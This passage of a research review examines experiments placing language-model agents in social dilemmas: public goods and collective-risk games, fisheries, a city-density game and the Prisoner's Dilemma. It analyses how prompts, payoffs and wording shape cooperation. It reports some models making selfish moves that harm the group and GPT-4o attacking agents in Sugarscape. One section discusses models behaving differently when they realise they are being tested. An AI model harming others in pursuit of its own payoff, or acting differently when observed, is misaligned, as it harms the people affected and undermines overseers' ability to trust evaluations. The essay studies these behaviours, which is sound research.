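*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) develops this worry into an argument about social norms that applies equally to social dilemmas. Rewards and punishments can only influence an agent that acts as if it cares about something, which the paper calls a stake. In most experiments, the experimenter supplies the stake, along with the world and the payoffs. Formal models already predict how agents pursuing such payoffs will behave, so when language models behave that way, the result follows largely from the payoffs. It shows that language models can pursue a goal they are given, but doesn't show what they would pursue without one.

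Leaving the goal out of the prompt does not fully solve the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell agents to maximise their payoffs, but their prompt named the public goods game and explained how the payoff was calculated. Experiments with people also set payoffs, but Anagnou and Salge respond that we already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what language models care about.

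They distinguish stakes that exist only while some text is in the prompt from "emulated" stakes, which a model inherits through training. In an experiment they give as an example, models abandoned correct answers after reading that everyone else had given a wrong one, though nobody had told them to value agreement. Training the models to follow instructions reduced this conformity, sharply in Gemma-2 and Llama-3, so the conformity probably came from the human text they had learned from earlier.

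Anagnou and Salge propose looking for norms in behaviour before asking what causes them. In a fishery, for example, researchers could check whether a group settles on a catch limit, whether the limit lasts when agents can no longer reward or punish each other, and whether other groups settle on different limits under similar conditions. To find the interest behind the norm, they would compare prompts that state a payoff with prompts that leave the model to decide what matters. They would also compare models before and after fine-tuning.

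The payoffs cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, though. Under the same instructions in GovSim, GPT-4o usually preserved the fish in the lake, while most other models depleted them. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens and o1-mini 27%. These differences must come from the models, but they may reflect how well the models do arithmetic or follow instructions rather than their motives.

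### What an assigned goal can still show

One reply to the objection is that deployed agents also get their goals from other people. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, count a user's interests among the objectives that an agent can pursue as its own. Thousands of assistants, each working for its own user, could overload a booking service whether or not the models are selfish by nature.

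This is a good reply when the experimenter's instruction resembles one a user would give, but often the instruction doesn't. Anagnou and Salge imagine an agent that buys supplies for a firm. It is told to "get a good deal", but its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and neither aim is scored. Its behavior depends on how the model weighs the two aims, so the model's disposition matters even though the agent has an assigned goal.

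The objection that the experimenter supplied the self-interest does not undermine conclusions drawn from comparing conditions under the same goal. *CoopEval* kept the instruction to maximise points and changed the remedy, so its results are evidence about the effects of contracts and repetition, however the models would have behaved without that instruction. The objection also does not undermine the training experiments of Piche and colleagues, because they varied the reward.

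These experiments mostly do not support claims about a model's character. The selfish programs in the 512-user simulation show what models write when asked for selfish strategies. The robberies in Artificial Leviathan are even weaker evidence about GPT-3.5's preferences, because agents with too little food had to rob. Differences between models given the same selfish instruction are useful to someone choosing a model for a similar job, but the least selfish model may be the one that follows the instruction least closely.

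### Contributing when it helps nobody

Huynh and colleagues tested what models do when nobody states a goal. In their collective risk game, six players start with 40 units each and try to reach a target of 120 in a common pool. One version has no risk of catastrophe if the group falls short. Players get nothing back from the pool, so contributing in this version leaves the contributor with fewer units and helps nobody.

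They also replaced loaded phrases, such as "climate account" and "disaster", with neutral ones. In a third version, they kept the neutral wording and told agents that they were in a paid experiment where only their own final cash payoff mattered. These are the average contributions per player:

| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
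|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Without a stated goal, four of the five models contributed about half their units or more for no benefit. Neither generosity nor fear of the catastrophe can explain this. An equal share of the target is 20 units, so the models may have treated contributing that amount as normal in such a game. A high cooperation rate can therefore be as misleading about a model's motives as a high defection rate.

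The selfish goal mostly removed the pointless contributions, but it did not make most models adjust their contributions to the risk. At 10% risk, a player keeps 36 units on average if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone contributes an equal share. Claude Haiku and Gemini still contributed their share, which would make sense for a very cautious player. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed a small amount at low risk and the full share at high risk.

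When Huynh and colleagues asked separately whether paying or keeping gave the higher average payoff, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they hardly adjusted their contributions.

No version included a goal of maximising the group's payoff, so the drop in contributions might have come from stating any clear goal, rather than a selfish one.

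Other experiments without a selfish instruction gave very different results. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when Li and Shirado asked for a direct answer, but in Sugarscape it attacked in most of the scarcity trials, even though the prompt stated no survival goal. A single level of "natural" selfishness would not explain both results.

### Choosing where to live

The largest experiment of this kind is by Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*. It places 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. A resident's reward depends on how full the block is. If ρ is the share of places taken,

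reward = 2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ if it is higher.

The reward peaks at 1 when a block is half full, so the best arrangement has 25 residents in every block and a total reward of 225. Residents earn a higher reward in a slightly crowded block than in a slightly empty one, which tempts them to crowd together. The prompt contains the formulas for both the personal and the collective reward, but no instruction about which to maximise.

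Li and colleagues classified each move by its effect on the mover's reward and on the total reward. In one example, a DeepSeek-R1 agent left a block of 26 residents for a block of 23. Its own reward fell from 0.98 to 0.96, but the 25 residents it left gained 0.02 each and the 23 it joined gained 0.04 each, so the total rose by 1.40. An o1-mini agent did roughly the reverse, raising its own reward by 0.02 and lowering the total by about 1.4. It explained that it valued its "personal satisfaction".

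The researchers used three prompts. Level 0 did not mention that other residents were making decisions too. Level 1 did, and asked agents to consider both rewards in their reasoning. Level 2 also asked them to think about how their actions would affect others' decisions. The results here are without communication, and the last three columns are for level 1:

| Model | Share of best total, levels 0 / 1 / 2 | Moves that helped the group but not the mover | Moves that hurt the group but not the mover | Moves that hurt both |
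|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86% / 86% / 94% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini | 86% / 86% / 85% | 0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% / 93% / 93% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 51.9% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 100% / 100% / 100% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists" and the other three "Altruistic Optimizers", and conclude that these are stable traits. The second group did reach the best total under every prompt, but the first group is less uniform. o3-mini was consistently selfish, but o1-mini made no selfish moves at level 2 without communication. Qwen2.5-7B made no selfish moves at any level without communication, and between a third and three-fifths of its moves hurt both itself and the group, which looks more like confusion than egoism.

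A public message board raised o1-mini's result at level 1 from 86% to 93%. Its most popular message was a call for residents to keep densities balanced by staying where they were. Moves that helped others without benefiting the mover rose only from 0.3% to 2.7%, while moves that benefited both rose from 11.5% to 20.5%, so little of the improvement seems to have come from sacrifice. The board made almost no difference to o3-mini's result.

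The experiment separates personal from group gain for each move, but not over time, because the best arrangement for the group also gives every resident the highest possible personal reward. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.02 now may expect to recover it soon, so a patient, self-interested agent could have made the same move as the DeepSeek-R1 agent in the example. That agent had a reward of 1 at its next decision.

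Bad outcomes can also persist without selfishness. o3-mini's final scores with the message board match a city with two empty blocks, six blocks of 32 residents and one of 33. A resident who left a block of 32 for an empty one would drop from 0.86 to 0.04, and the city's total would fall by 0.20. Even an altruist would stay unless others moved too. The city by then has a coordination problem, although selfish moves may have created it.

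### How much depends on the wording?

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers gave them the same strategic persona in different formats. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version and 23.0% of the time with a descriptive one. GPT-5.2 would therefore look cooperative or uncooperative depending on which version the experimenter chose.

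The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

In three of the four models, the persona effect was larger when two copies played each other than when one played against a fixed strategy. Against fixed strategies, changing the persona from plain to descriptive shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27.1 points on average. Two copies can respond to each other's defections, so a small initial difference can grow. Testing one agent against a script may underestimate how sensitive a group result is to the persona.

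The two versions were meant to describe the same persona, but a longer description can also change the emphasis, so some of the effect may come from meaning rather than format. Not every result is this sensitive to wording. In Huynh and colleagues' study, two rewordings barely changed the contributions of four of the five models. o1-mini free-rode less when the public goods game was rewritten as a community project, but it still defected far more than Llama. In Rehm's fishery, by contrast, the vote changed greatly depending on whether a law removed a member immediately or in a later crisis.

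Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers state their claim in advance, list the changes that should not affect it, and then test those changes. If a result disappears when the persona description is reformatted as a table, it is specific to the original prompt.

### Famous games and obvious tests

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears many times in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, tested whether models were also familiar with the naming game, where paired agents earn points for choosing the same word and a whole population can settle on one. They showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it reminded them of. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, which is to repeat it. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and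 Törnberg argue that agents might be reproducing published findings instead of forming their own conventions.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiment, disagreed in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, because an agent that knows the game still cannot tell which word will win. The models also assumed that they had a single partner, and an agent that rigidly repeated its first successful word would have made it harder for the population to agree. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established word, which should not have happened if the agents were following a memorised script.

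This defence is much weaker for social dilemmas. A naming game has many equally good answers, but a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma has a textbook answer, and decades of published results show how people play it. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede a similar point about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. In their informal tests, most models attributed their choices to the existing literature.

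Changing the names may not be enough, because a model can recognise the structure. The hidden recipes in OpenSocialJax are a better safeguard, since no model can have memorised them. But the prompts in those worlds still explain the dilemma, so a model could recognise the story of a polluted river and free-riders.

A model might also behave differently because it realises it is being tested. The dilemma experiments give only indirect evidence of this. Telling Sugarscape agents that they were players in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attacks but not Gemini-2.5-Pro's. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt called the game a collective-risk social dilemma, and removing that name along with the loaded wording made little difference for most models. Their selfish prompt introduced the goal and the phrase "paid experiment" together, so the effect of mentioning an experiment can't be separated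 from the effect of the goal. A direct test would present the same decision as an experiment to some agents and as ordinary work to others.

### Do small simulations speak to real populations?

Lee and colleagues propose four properties of a valid society of AI agents: objectives that belong to each agent or its user, shared rules and governance, autonomy, and a large population with sustained interaction. They think no existing system has all four. GovSim's agents have their own objectives, but five agents are far too few. The 512-user simulation is larger, but its programs are fixed before play begins. Lee and colleagues classify automated trading as a society of the people who deploy the programs, and they would probably classify this simulation the same way.

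The second property would exclude many of the settings where social dilemmas are most likely. In this framework, independent agents on the open internet with no shared rules are not a society, but they can still overload a website, as the programs gathering training data did. A simulation that fails these criteria can therefore still be informative about a real dilemma if it includes the features that cause the dilemma.

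Some of those features, such as trading rules, are easy to overlook. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave four buyers and four sellers the same values, costs and payoff instructions under five sets of trading rules. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when they submitted sealed bids and a program matched them, but 56.4% when random pairs bargained. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81.0% in bargaining and 35.2% in an auction where agents took turns to accept or post offers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33.2% in bargaining and 81.4% in the auction. Which of the two models did better therefore depended on which of these two sets of rules was used.

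This was a market rather than a social dilemma, but the same caution applies to a world "without rules", because its designers still decide who acts first, who sees what and when agents can talk. In GovSim, for example, the designers had agents make their first catch before any discussion.

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, want researchers to replace fixed tasks with worlds that change along with their agents. Such worlds could reveal behaviour that cannot arise in a 12-month fishery. But the behaviour would be harder to trace to a cause, as it was in Emergence World when roles, models and neighbours all varied together.

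### A design that could separate the two

A better experiment would vary the instruction and the situation independently. Each model could play four versions: no stated goal, its own payoff as the goal, the group's payoff as the goal, and an ordinary user request such as "get this done quickly". Researchers would word each version three ways and present it both as an experiment and as routine work.

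They would also need three sets of payoffs. The first would create a real dilemma. In the second, contributing would help nobody, as in the zero-risk game. In the third, the best choice for the agent would also be the best for the group, so a poor result would suggest a lack of skill. With 30 groups per condition, this makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 30 = 2,160 runs per model, which is practical for a short game.

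Suppose a model contributes 80% of its units in the dilemma when given no goal and 20% when told that only its own payoff matters. The instruction has a large effect. If the model, given no goal, also contributes 75% when this helps nobody, most of its cooperation in the dilemma is probably habit. If it contributes nothing when this helps nobody, concern for the group is a more plausible explanation, although the model might also expect the others to reciprocate. Scripted partners that never respond to its contributions would help separate these two explanations.

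The story should be unfamiliar, and agents should learn some of the payoffs through play. Where developers publish a model both before and after fine-tuning, researchers could run both versions to see whether a tendency came from the fine-tuning. Even then, a prompt that states no goal could still influence the agents, because it has to describe the situation somehow. In GovSim, adding a statement that the agents' relations were neutral usually lowered their scores.
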